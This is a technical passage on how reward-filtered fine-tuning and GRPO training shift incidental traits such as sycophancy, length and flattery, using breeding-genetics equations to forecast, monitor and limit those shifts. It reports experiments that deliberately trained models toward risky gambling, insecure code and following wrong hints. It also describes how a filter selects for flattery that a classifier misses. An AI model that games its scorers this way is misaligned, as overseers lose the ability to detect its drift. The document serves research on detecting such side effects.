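*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through every saved stage of training in several openly documented models, including SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu. Most of it appeared during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Preference training played a secondary role, contrary to the common view that it is the main cause. The preference stage in these models mostly used methods that learn directly from pairs of better and worse responses, rather than reward-ranked filtering or reinforcement learning against a reward model.

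The finding is compatible with that of Shapira and colleagues, who explain how selection changes the level of a trait but not where that level came from. It does mean that a team cannot attribute all of a filtered model's sycophancy to the filter. Attributing sycophancy to supervised fine-tuning can also overlook a filter, since many developers now use a reward model or a checker to choose the examples for that stage.

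### A test on filtering loops

In July 2026, a researcher published the results of a five-week project that applied the breeding equations to filtered fine-tuning. The researcher first trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt. A judge compared each one with an alternative answer, and the model trained on the two that the judge ranked highest. The researcher then measured the trained disposition again on separate prompts. For gambling, the measure was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For code, the untrained base model rated, from 0 to 1, how insecure the trained model's self-described coding habits were.

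The forecast multiplied "spread" (σ_Y), the standard deviation of the disposition scores within a pool, by "agreement" (ρ), the correlation of those scores with the judge's preferences. The product should equal the difference between the kept answers and the pool. Over 367 rounds, it explained 80% of the variance in that difference.

The researcher's formula leaves out selection intensity (i), the number of standard deviations by which the selected draws exceed the mean on average. Including it would have changed little here, because i is 0.95 for the best two of six draws from a bell curve. For best-of-64, i is 2.34, so a team using the same formula would underestimate the difference by more than half.

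The researcher forecast the effect of training by assuming full transmission, meaning that the model's next score would equal the average score of the kept answers. Over 340 rounds, this forecast was off by an average of 0.081 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change.

Full transmission may be easier to achieve for a choice between two gambles than for overall quality. In *AlpacaFarm*, filtered fine-tuning (there called expert iteration) raised the model's win rate against a fixed opponent from 36.7% to 41.9% with simulated judges, while best-of-1024 at inference reached 45.0%. With human judges, fine-tuning raised the win rate from 44.3% to 45.7%, while best-of-1024 reached 50.7%. If the training answers were about as good as the best-of-1024 answers, the model acquired roughly 60% of their advantage according to simulated judges and 20% according to human judges.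 Both estimates are rough, because each win rate has a margin of error of nearly two points.

#### Forecasting a whole run

The project's most useful result for planning is its forecast of a whole run from the first round. The researcher measured spread, agreement and the composition of the pool in that round, then applied the same rule repeatedly with these values fixed. The forecast of the final score was off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The average error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the change happened in the first rounds, as expected if selection uses up variation, and this makes the later rounds easier to forecast.

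Much of the remaining error arose because agreement changed during the run. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seed, some ended with higher scores and others with lower ones. A forecast that fixes agreement at its first-round value must be nearly the same for all such runs.

A small chance difference can grow in this way if training changes what the judge sees. Suppose the judge scores fluent reasoning but does not score risk. One run keeps slightly more risky answers in the first round by chance, so the model gets better at arguing for risk. The judge then scores the risky answers higher because their reasoning is more fluent, and the next round keeps more of them. With another seed, the cautious answers get the early advantage. Agreement starts near zero in both runs and then moves in opposite directions, much as a genetic correlation can change sign when selection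 changes the frequencies of the genes behind it.

The researcher also simulated runs with random errors added to the measurement, the judge's choices and the training. The final scores varied about as much as in the real runs (standard deviation 0.387, compared with 0.370), and the simulated runs changed direction about as often. The bands meant to contain 80% of the final scores contained 89%, so they were somewhat too wide. Some of the similarity is expected, because the researcher set the size of the errors from the experiment's own data. Still, a band is more informative than a single number when a run's direction depends on the seed.

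Two further runs tested whether changing the variety of answers or the judge's preference would change the outcome. In the first, the answers had become so alike that the score no longer moved, and adding answers from the base model allowed selection to work again. In the second, the score for risk had climbed almost to the maximum, and it fell after the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer. Both results match what the formula predicts, though each comes from a single experiment.

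The dispositions in this project were large and deliberately installed, and most answers to a question about gambles differ mainly in which gamble they choose. Many real side effects are smaller and less closely tied to what the judge evaluates. With a typical error of 0.081, a habit that becomes three percentage points more common each round would be hard to distinguish from one that doesn't change.

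### The Price equation during reinforcement learning

Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on reinforcement learning with GRPO. Like best-of-n, GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, but it also makes the below-average ones less likely.

The first experiment was a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which determined its chance of a reward, and either had or lacked a trait that did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common overall when it was more common among high-quality answers, and rarer when it was more common among low-quality ones. The Price calculation reproduced every curve, which was guaranteed because nothing had to be estimated.

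In the simulation, with at least 64 sampled responses per update, the estimated total change was within about 0.005 of the exact value at the end of the run. With fewer, the error could reach 0.024. Real language models may need larger samples because their responses vary far more.

#### Learning to follow wrong hints

The next experiment used a real but very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options. In five conditions, each training prompt included a hint from the user, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run lasted 100 updates, with three random seeds per condition.

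To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues asked each of 512 test questions with two different wrong hints. They calculated how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint recommended it than when the hint recommended a different wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. With hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, the score hardly changed. Averaged over seeds, the Price estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

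The 25% condition works as a control because, with four options, copying a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing. When the hint is right half the time, each of the other options is right only a sixth of the time, so copying succeeds three times as often as guessing among them. But a model that could reliably do the arithmetic would lose reward by copying that hint, so the same training data might make a stronger model less sycophantic.

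Nothing was wrong with the reward in this experiment. The model learned to follow hints because doing so helped on the training prompts, and the habit became harmful only when the hints were wrong. Comparing the rewards of answers that followed the hint with those of answers that did not would have revealed the problem, but checking the reward model for errors would not have.

#### Internal features

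The last experiment followed 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, each a pattern of activity inside the network, during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Before training, five features correlated positively with correct answers, five correlated negatively, and five had almost no correlation. The positive group generally became more active and the negative group less active, while the last group stayed close to its starting level overall. For the first two groups, the Price estimates of the change at each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes, with a slope of 1.02.

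The features stopped changing after three to five of the 20 updates, although the model kept getting better at the problems. Its share of correct answers during training rose from about 16% to 63% over the whole run. A trait can therefore level off well before the reward does, and extrapolating from the first few updates to all 20 would have greatly overestimated the total change in the features.

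In these runs, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one they measured. When they repeated the experiment with all layers trainable, the second Price term, E[wΔz], was no longer zero. For the five features that correlated positively with correct answers, this term was on average about 55% as large as the total change. For the five that correlated negatively, it was about 2%.

For one feature, the two terms had opposite signs. Its initial correlation with correct answers was 0.26, and selection alone would have raised its average activity by about 0.10 over the first three updates. But the same text activated the feature less after training, which lowered the average by about 0.15, so the feature became less active overall. This happened in all three runs, and a check with fresh samples confirmed both signs. A forecast based on the initial correlation would have wrongly predicted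 an increase.

### Accounting for a change and forecasting it

The correlation of 0.98 and the R² of 0.80 measure different things, so the higher figure is not necessarily stronger support for the equations. Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting, not forecasting. They took their weights from the updated model, so for a trait with fixed scores, the estimate can differ from the measurement only through sampling error. The close match shows that a few hundred to a thousand responses are enough to account for a change in a small model.

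The table lists what each calculation requires. Only the last one has to wait until the model has changed.

| Calculation | Information needed | Earliest time | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of agreeing and correcting answers (Shapira and colleagues) | Scored sample answers | Before selection | Forecast of direction |
| Initial correlation between a feature and reward (Soubki and colleagues) | Scored answers from the starting model | Before training | Forecast of direction, if the feature's scores stay fixed |
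| Spread times agreement (July 2026 project) | The judge's preferences in one pool | Before fine-tuning | Forecast of the kept answers |
| Average of the kept answers (July 2026 project) | The kept answers | Before fine-tuning | Forecast of one round |
| First-round values applied repeatedly (July 2026 project) | One judged round | After the first judging | Forecast of the whole run |
| Price covariance (Soubki and colleagues) | The model before and after an update | After the update | Accounting |

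The R² of 0.80 supports using the short formula in place of a full list of kept answers, but it is a less demanding test than the forecasts of the next score and the final score. The judge's preferences determined both the agreement and which answers the loop kept, so the product summarized a selection whose outcome was already known. The score forecasts could have failed, because training could have produced a different result.

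Soubki and colleagues explain that a forecast would need to add to their method a rule for how the model and the trait scores change from one step to the next. They suggest either making further assumptions, as Lande did in genetics, or proposing a rule and checking it by experiment. The July project proposed and tested a very simple rule, in which spread and agreement keep their first-round values. This rule fails in the runs that diverged by seed, and the obvious improvement would be to measure agreement again each round.

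### What these experiments leave untested

The models in the two 2026 studies of training had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models of their time. Size could affect the forecasts in either direction. A larger model may reproduce the kept answers more faithfully, which would bring transmission closer to 1. It may also generalise more from the same text. Emergent misalignment, for example, mostly affected the largest of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

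The runs were also short. The July project reported errors for forecasts up to four rounds ahead, while RAFT runs lasted 10 to 18 rounds. The GRPO runs lasted 20 or 100 updates, but each update changes the model much less than a full round of filtering and fine-tuning does. Neither study tested whether a forecast from the first round remains useful after the reward levels off or after a developer retrains the reward model.

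The July project relied on a judge's comparisons or a fixed rule, and Soubki and colleagues relied on checks for correct answers, so neither study used a reward model trained on human preferences. The studies of length and sycophancy did use such reward models, but they mostly examined reinforcement learning or filtering at inference. A study could fill the gap between these two groups by writing down a forecast for an incidental trait before running a filtered fine-tuning loop with a learned reward model.

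The choice of traits also limits these forecasts. The researchers knew which traits they were looking for and measured them on prompts similar to those used in training. No forecast covered a change in an unrelated task. Meta could have used these equations to predict its problem with rhyme only if someone had thought to score the poems for rhyme.

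## Detecting and limiting side effects during a run

A team that saves the pool of responses from every round can first think of measuring a trait such as rhyme in the fourth round and still find out when the model began to lose it. The rejected responses are as important as the kept ones, because the correlation between reward and a trait depends on both. The pools take up little space, about 130 megabytes for a RAFT round with 32 responses per prompt at 2 kilobytes per response.

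### What to record in each round

1. Save every response with its prompt, any added instruction, its reward, the sampling settings, the random seed and whether the filter kept it.
2. Score a broad list of traits in the pool and in the kept set, using scorers that stay the same throughout the run.
3. Estimate ρ and σ_Y again from the new pool, and write down the forecast before fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tune the model. Then fine-tune a control from the same checkpoint, on one randomly chosen response from each pool.
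5. Score the old model, the new model and the control on a fixed set of test prompts. Include some prompts unlike those in the loop, since a side effect may appear only there.

Selection changes the correlations, so they need to be estimated again each time. Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging issues in genomic selection*, say that livestock breeders can tell whether genetic parameters have changed only by estimating them in each generation. They cite a study of pigs in which the heritability of some traits halved and the genetic correlations between production and fertility became more extreme.

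The control separates the effect of selection from the effect of training. Suppose answers grow by 12 words in the filtered model and by 9 in the control. Selection then accounts for only 3 of the 12 words, so a better reward model would leave most of the growth in place. The control requires one extra fine-tuning run per round but no extra sampling or scoring, because it uses the same pools.

A control restarted from the latest checkpoint each round measures the effect of only that round. To measure the total effect of selection, a team needs a control that runs alongside the filtered model from the start, like the unselected Leghorns and Holsteins. This control has to generate its own pools every round, and it drifts by chance, as an unselected flock does.

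### How many responses and how many runs

The number of responses needed from each of two models is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²,

where σ is the trait's standard deviation and δ is the shift to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size δ. For the 2.8-point shift in the running example, with a standard deviation of 10, n is 200. Detecting a shift half as large takes 800. Rare habits need far more: about 2,300 responses per model to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

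The 200 responses should be independent, which in practice means one response to each of 200 prompts. Both models should answer the same prompts, so that differences between prompts cancel out. If the average also varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 10, using a separate set of prompts for each model would double the required number of responses to 400.

Eight responses to each of 25 prompts also make 200 responses, but they give a less precise estimate of the shift if it varies from prompt to prompt. If it varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is 1.4 points with 25 prompts and 1.1 with 200 prompts.

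Scoring more responses measures one trained model more precisely, but a run with another random seed might have given a different result. Suppose the trait's average score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. Showing that the filter causes a 2.8-point shift would then take about nine filtered runs and nine control runs, with 200 responses from each. Few teams can afford that many full-size runs. Two or three seeds will at least reveal a large spread, such as the one in the July 2026 gambling and code experiments.

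A team can strengthen the signal with less work by training another copy on the lowest-scoring response in each pool. If selection works equally well in both directions, the two copies differ by twice the shift, and 50 responses from each are enough. Breeders who select a high line and a low line gain the same advantage, but the medaka and the *Brassica* plants responded unequally in the two directions, so a team should still compare each copy with the control.

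### Testing many traits

A team that checks 100 traits, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect five false alarms per round even if nothing has changed. Geneticists have the same problem when they look for links between DNA markers and traits. Misztal and colleagues report that studies with small datasets often find many links, while those with much larger datasets find only a few.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 100 traits is tested at 0.05%. This raises the number of responses needed from 200 to about 480. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real changes. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations*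 uses Holm's method to compare breeding methods.

Retesting is often more practical than correcting for multiple comparisons. A team can screen all 100 traits at the 5% level, then use 200 new responses from each model to retest only the traits that raised an alarm. Of five false alarms, an average of 0.25 will recur. For a few traits that would do serious harm, such as giving dangerous advice, it makes sense to skip the correction and investigate every alarm.

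A trait can change without triggering an alarm. With 200 responses from each model, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points either side of the estimate, so an estimated change of zero is compatible with a rise of 1.9 points. The team should decide before the run how large a change it would accept, then check whether the whole interval lies within that limit.

### Traits nobody thought to list

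A classifier can detect that two models differ without identifying how. The team trains it to tell the filtered model's answers from the control's, then tests it on new prompts. With 400 test answers, half from each model, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so a result well above 55% means something has changed. The test is not very sensitive to a change in any single trait. If the 2.8-point shift were the only difference, even a perfect classifier would be right 55.6% of the time.

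To find out what has changed, people can read the responses that the classifier sorted most confidently, or have a language model describe the differences between two unlabelled sets. Each suggested difference then needs a scorer and a test on new responses, because a reader can always find some difference between two sets of text. Once a trait is on the list, the team can score it in all the saved pools to see when it began to change. Unstructured reading is also useful, and is how Meta noticed the loss of rhyme in Llama 2.

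None of these methods can detect a change in behaviour that the test prompts never elicit. For example, a model that has become hostile only when asked about politics will show no hostility on a test made of arithmetic questions.

### Selecting less

The most obvious remedy is to run fewer rounds or use a smaller n. In the running example, stopping after one round of best-of-8 instead of three reduces the shift from 6.1 points to 2.8, but it also reduces the reward gain in the same proportion, from 3.0 standard deviations to 1.4.

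Weaker selection improves that ratio only if the highest-scoring samples have worse traits than moderately high-scoring ones. For example, when persuasive errors fill the top 2% of a ranking, best-of-64 usually selects one and best-of-2 rarely does. Stopping early also helps when a side effect appears late in training, as emergent misalignment did in most of Schreiber and Goldstein's affected runs.

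### Minimum thresholds

In independent culling, breeders set a minimum standard for each trait, reject any animal that fails one of them, however good it is on the others, and select among the rest. A filtering loop can do the same by discarding every response that is too long or too flattering before it picks the one with the highest reward.

A mild threshold can be enough to offset the side effect. With ρ = 0.2 and best-of-8, discarding the 10% of responses with the highest trait scores roughly cancels the 2.8-point rise. The reward gain falls by about 8%, partly because the discarded responses had slightly above-average rewards and partly because the filter has fewer responses to choose from.

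Thresholds also save money. In *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling*, Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021) point out that breeders can cull in stages and measure expensive traits only on the survivors. Similarly, a developer can run a word count on every response and pay for a human or model judgement only on those that pass.

The gain from culling depends on where the breeder sets the thresholds. Batista and colleagues simulated 20 cycles of crop breeding, choosing 50 parents from 5,000 plants each time, for two traits with an initial genetic correlation of −0.5. When they set the best possible thresholds in every cycle, culling gained about as much as selection on a weighted sum of the traits. Culling equally hard on both traits gained less, even when the traits were equally valuable.

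A threshold still lets the trait change within the permitted range. If the limit is 400 words and the average answer has 200, the average can rise for several rounds before the limit has much effect. A strict threshold can also reject every response to a prompt, which removes that prompt from the training data. With best-of-8 and a threshold that half of all responses fail, this happens to one prompt in 256 on average, and much more often to prompts on which the model usually fails.

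### Selection indices

A selection index avoids the all-or-nothing choice by adding the traits together, so that an excellent answer can make up for being slightly too long. L. N. Hazel set out the method in 1943. If **a** lists how much the breeder values a unit of each trait, the best weights for the observed scores are

b = P⁻¹Ga,

where P and G are the same matrices as in Lande's equation. In a filtering loop with full transmission, G equals P, and the weights are simply the values in **a**. If transmission differs between traits, each value should be multiplied by that trait's transmission, so a trait that fine-tuning barely passes on gets little weight.

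Crop breeders can take the values from market prices. Marulanda, Mi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*, used German wheat prices, which were €17.23 per 100 kg for fodder wheat and €2 more for a good baking grade. They gave grain yield a weight of 1 and baking quality a weight of 2/17.23, or about 0.12. In their calculations for two traits, index selection gained more than independent culling. Flattery has no market price, so a developer has to decide how much reward to give up to avoid it.

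Adding a trait to the index can reverse its decline, as it did for fertility breeding values in dairy cows. In *Evaluation of selection strategies in dual-purpose and specialized breeding of indigenous chicken*, Miyumo, Wasike and colleagues (2024) calculated the trade-off for a Kenyan flock bred for both meat and eggs. The table shows the forecast change per generation.

| Trait | Growth and egg traits only | Antibodies added | Antibodies and feed intake added |
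|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 12 weeks | +47.2 g | +44.6 g | +35.2 g |
| Eggs in the first 12 weeks of laying | +1.04 | +0.99 | +0.59 |
| Antibodies against Newcastle disease | −0.72 ng/ml | +0.60 ng/ml | +0.25 ng/ml |
| Daily feed intake | +6.5 g | +4.3 g | −1.1 g |
| Egg weight (never in the goal) | −0.85 g | −1.11 g | −1.73 g |

Adding antibodies alone to the index reduced the gains in weight and eggs only slightly. Adding feed intake as well reduced the gain in weight by a quarter and the gain in eggs by over 40%. Egg weight, which the goal never included, declined twice as fast under the index with the most traits as under the one with the fewest. The traits that remain outside the score therefore need to be rechecked after each correction.

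### Holding a trait still

A restricted index improves some traits while holding another constant. *Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint* traces the idea to Kempthorne and Nordskog. For a filtering loop, a few lines of algebra give both the index and the improvement lost by holding the trait constant.

Measure the reward R and the trait Y in standard deviations from the pool's mean, and let the index be I = R − bY. Selection on I leaves Y unchanged if the two are uncorrelated. Their covariance is

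Cov(I, Y) = ρ − b,

so b has to equal ρ. With that weight,

Var(I) = 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ², and

Cov(I, R) = 1 − ρ².

Selecting on I with intensity i raises the reward by i · Cov(I, R)/σ_I, which is

i · √(1 − ρ²).

The filter therefore keeps √(1 − ρ²) of its original reward gain. This is 98% when ρ is 0.2, 95% when it is 0.3 and 71% when it is 0.7, so holding a weakly correlated trait constant loses very little of the gain. For several traits, ρ² becomes the share of reward variance that they explain together. Ten traits that are uncorrelated with each other and each have a ρ of 0.2 explain 40% of the variance, which leaves 77% of the gain.

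In ordinary units, the penalty per unit of the trait is ρσ_R/σ_Y, the slope from regressing reward on the trait within pools. A smaller penalty is often a good compromise. With ρ = 0.2, using half this penalty halves the side effect and reduces the reward gain by only 0.5%.

The next table compares the options for one round with ρ = 0.2, σ_Y = 10 points and full transmission.

| Filter | Reward gain (standard deviations) | Shift in the trait (points) |
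|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 on reward alone | 1.42 | 2.8 |
| Best-of-4 on reward alone | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| Best-of-8 after discarding the most extreme 10% | 1.31 | about 0 |
| Best-of-8 with the penalty at half strength | 1.42 | 1.4 |
| Best-of-8 with a restricted index | 1.39 | 0 |

A selection index does not keep a trait constant unless it includes a restriction on that trait. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices* compares three indices after 30 simulated years of breeding for higher yield, less chalky grain and stable plant height. Hazel's type of index reduced chalkiness the most but also produced the tallest plants, with a median height of about 6.0 on the simulation's scale, compared with 3.1 under the simplest index.

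#### When the trait score becomes a target

Once a trait score is part of the filter, errors in the score affect which responses survive. Suppose real flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with reward, and a flattery classifier has a correlation of 0.8 with real flattery and makes errors unrelated to reward. The classifier's score then has a correlation of 0.24 with reward, and a restricted index will hold that score constant. Real flattery will still rise at 37% of its former rate, because the filter now selects for flattery that the classifier misses.

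The remedy is to use a second scorer only to monitor the run. It should differ as much as possible from the one in the filter, since two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same cases. A person reading 50 answers may be a better check than a third classifier.

#### How an index changes the correlations

Selecting answers on the sum of two qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, makes the qualities negatively correlated, because among answers with the same total, those with more accuracy have less clarity. If the qualities start out uncorrelated and equally variable, one round of best-of-8 with exact copying reduces the variance of their sum to 37% of its original value but leaves the variance of their difference unchanged, so their correlation falls from 0 to −0.46.

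Batista and colleagues measured the same effect over 20 cycles. With nearly perfect measurement of breeding values, the genetic correlation became 64% more unfavourable under the index and 29% more unfavourable under culling. With poor measurement, the figures were 17% and 9%. A disadvantage of culling was that it used up more of the variation in each trait.

A restricted index has a related problem. It uses up the variation in reward that has nothing to do with the trait and leaves the rest. With ρ = 0.3, one round of best-of-8 raises the correlation between reward and the trait to 0.46, which reduces the share of the possible reward gain that a round keeps from 95% to 89%. The penalty in ordinary units remains correct because the slope has not changed. But holding the trait constant gives up more of the possible gain each round, and if a team drops the penalty late in the run, the trait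 will move faster than it would have at the start.

### Residual feed intake and length-corrected rewards

Chickens that grow faster eat more, so a breeder who selects for low feed intake gets smaller chickens. To avoid this, breeders use residual feed intake, which is the feed a bird eats minus the amount predicted from its weight and growth. If the prediction comes from a regression on observed records, the residual has no correlation with growth across the flock. Selecting on the residual often still changes growth.

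Suppose each extra gram of growth goes with 1.0 g of extra feed in the observed records but with 1.2 g in the inherited parts of the two traits. Subtracting 1.0 g of feed for each gram of growth gives a residual that still rises by 0.2 g with each gram of inherited growth. Birds with a low residual therefore tend to carry genes for slow growth, even though the residual and growth are uncorrelated in the records.

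In 56,649 broilers, Mebratie, Madsen and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic parameters for body weight and different definitions of residual feed intake*, found a genetic correlation between residual feed intake and growth of between 0.11 and 0.32, although the observed correlation was zero by construction. Selecting the best 10% on older males' residual feed intake lowered the breeding value for growth by 33.8 g, in birds that gained an average of 619 g during the test. When they calculated the residual from genetic covariances instead, growth hardly changed. Feed intake then fell by 58 g rather than 98 g, because less of the saving came from smaller birds.

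*Bayesian estimation of direct and correlated responses to selection* (Shirali, Varley and Jensen, 2018) reports a similar result in pigs. The genetic correlation between the ordinary residual and daily gain was 0.35. Selecting on the ordinary residual lowered the breeding value for daily gain by 35 g, while selecting on the genetic version left it unchanged. Both studies calculated these changes from the breeding values of the selected animals, so the changes are forecasts for the next generation.

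In an analysis of beef cattle, the genetic version reduces methane only slightly less than direct selection does. Nguyen, Martínez-Álvaro and colleagues (2026), in *Optimisation of selection for methane mitigation by integrating production traits*, forecast that direct selection would cut methane by 17% per generation. A scheme that also used production records and stomach microbes would cut it by 23% but reduce daily weight gain by 14%. Selection on a genetic residual, which spares growth and carcass weight, would cut methane by 15%.

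#### Correcting a reward for length

To correct a reward for length, the developer regresses reward on length and selects answers by the ordinary residual. The simplest form of the chicken breeder's problem does not arise here, because the model trains on the kept text itself. If the kept answers are no longer than those in the pool, copying them faithfully should not make answers to the same prompts longer.

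Length can still change if the developer fits the regression across all prompts together, because the regression then mostly captures differences between prompts, and the correlation within pools may remain. It can also change because a straight line misses curved relationships, as it does in the one-round forecast.

The closest counterpart to the inherited correlation is a change that doesn't appear in the kept text. Suppose the corrected reward favours answers that cover every exception to a rule. On the loop's short factual prompts, these answers can be no longer than others because they leave out something else. But when a user asks for open-ended advice, the same habit may add three paragraphs. The correction has removed the correlation between reward and length in the pool, but reward still correlates with a habit that lengthens answers to other kinds of prompts.

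Breeders solve this by correcting for what the offspring inherit. A developer can approximate this by setting the penalty based on the new model's answers instead of the kept set's. If the filtered model writes longer answers than the control on a broad set of prompts, the penalty is too weak, even if the kept set looks balanced. The adjusted penalty will be right only for prompts like those tested.

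Some of the length may also be worth keeping. When a model gets more answers right by working through the steps, a full correction for length penalises those steps. Comparing the accuracy of models trained with and without the correction will show whether this has happened.

### Keeping variation

Indices and thresholds change the direction of selection, but they do not replace the variation that it uses up. Breeders can limit this loss with optimal contribution selection, which Misztal and colleagues mention as a way to manage inbreeding. The breeder chooses the share cᵢ of the next generation that each animal should produce, maximising the average breeding value, Σ cᵢgᵢ, while keeping the average relationship among the parents, ΣΣ cᵢcⱼaᵢⱼ, below a limit. A bull slightly worse than the best may therefore get many offspring if he is unrelated to the others.

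A filtering loop can use similarity between responses in place of relatedness. Suppose three answers to a prompt have rewards of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.5, and the first two are nearly identical. Keeping the first and third instead of the first two lowers the average reward from 2.95 to 2.75 but preserves two ways of answering. The method preserves only the kind of variety that the similarity measure captures. If the measure compares words, the filter may keep two paraphrases of one argument and discard a different argument that is worded like one of them.

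#### Older answers

Developers can store complete checkpoints, which restore an earlier model exactly, much as livestock breeders can store frozen semen and return to it decades later. Developers can also add the best answers from earlier models to the training data, as Meta did to recover its model's ability to rhyme.

Older answers need a reserved share of the training data because they rarely score higher than newer ones. Suppose a pool contains six answers from a model that has had one round of best-of-8 and two from the starting model. If the trained model exactly reproduces the distribution of selected answers, each of its six answers is as good as the best of eight starting answers, so the pool is equivalent to 50 starting answers. The top-scoring answer is then one of the two older ones only 2 times in 50, or 4% of the time. If the six newer answers come from a model that has had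 two rounds, this falls to 0.5%.

Training on answers reserved from earlier rounds can restore skills the model has lost, but it also brings back the earlier models' faults. If the reward model has been retrained since those answers were scored, the team should rescore them before choosing which to use.

#### Reference data in every round

Ferbach and colleagues analysed a loop that mixes reference data into each round, either real examples or samples from the starting model. For every unit of reference data, it uses λ units of filtered responses, so the filtered share is λ/(1 + λ). Their Theorem 2.3 says that if the loop starts from the reference distribution, the average of e^r in every later round exceeds its starting value by at least

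(λ/(1 + λ)³) · ((K − 1)/K) · Var_ref[e^r]/e^(r*).

This lower bound is the first factor times the minimum gain from one round of filtering without reference data. The first factor is at most 4/27, or about 0.15, when λ is 0.5. The real gain can be much larger than the bound. In the first round, it is exactly λ/(1 + λ) of the gain from filtering without reference data, or one third when λ is 0.5.

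Theorem 2.4 limits how far the model can move. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), then

KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

Under this condition, filtered responses make up less than 1/K of the data. With eight responses per prompt, that is less than 12.5%, a small share if a team wants the filter to have much effect.

The limit exists because choosing one of K responses multiplies any response's probability by at most K. If less than 1/K of the data is filtered this way and the rest always comes from the reference, no response can become more than 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times as common as it was in the reference, however many rounds are run. With K = 8 and a filtered share of 10%, the maximum is 4.5, so a habit found in 1% of reference answers can never exceed 4.5%. The theorem concerns the softer filter that chooses at random in proportion to e^r, but this argument also covers best-of-n, which multiplies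 a response's probability by at most n.

Mixing in reference data limits the loss of a habit at any filtered share. If half of the data is reference data, a habit found in 10% of reference answers can't fall below 5%, however low the reward model scores it. These limits assume that the trained model fits the mixture perfectly.

Ferbach and colleagues also tested mixing on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500, favouring those a classifier recognised most confidently. The score did not specify a class, but some classes are easier to recognise than others. When the model trained only on kept images, the class proportions became increasingly unequal over the rounds. When it trained on two parts real images to one part filtered, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before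 levelling off.

Reference data slows the wanted change along with the side effects. It also preserves any faults it contains. If the starting model already flatters users, its own answers are a poor reference.

#### New prompts and other samplers

Fresh prompts reduce memorisation and give the filter pools of answers that still differ. A team can also choose prompts by how much their answers vary, but this changes the mix of subjects, so the test prompts have to stay fixed. Cattle breeders have considered a similar method. According to Misztal and colleagues, ranking parents partly on how much their offspring are expected to vary could raise the chance of breeding a top-ranking Holstein by 36%, although it would improve the overall response by only 3.6%.

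When a pool contains only near-copies, adding answers from another model, or from the base model as in the July 2026 project, can give the filter differences to select from again. The added answers also bring in traits that the filter never selected. A control trained on randomly chosen answers from the same mixed pools will show how much of any later shift came from the added answers.

### Warning signs and remedies

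| Warning sign | What to try first | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A trait moves in the filtered model but not in the control | A restricted index, or a threshold on the trait | The trait's scorer becomes a target |
| The filtered model and the control move together | Different sampling settings, fewer passes through the data, or reference data | Reference data has faults of its own |
| The kept set matches the pool, but the filtered model moves further than the control | A penalty set by the new model's answers | The penalty is wrong for other kinds of prompt |
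| The trait score stays flat, but a separate scorer or human readers find a change | A new scorer, applied to all the saved pools | The new scorer misses the same cases |
| ρ changes size or sign between rounds | A new forecast, and a check after every round | Too few responses make ρ appear to change |
| Two traits in the index become strongly negatively correlated | New weights and new sources of variation | Gains in one trait still cost the other |
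| Answers in a pool are near-copies | Fresh prompts, another sampler, or a limit on similarity | Variety returns in wording only |
| A rare skill is disappearing | A reserved share of older answers | Old faults return with the skill |
| Runs with different seeds end far apart | More seeds and fewer rounds | The average hides a bad run |
| A classifier separates the filtered model from the control, but no listed trait explains why | Reading the clearest cases and testing each suggestion on new responses | The important change appears only on prompts outside the test |
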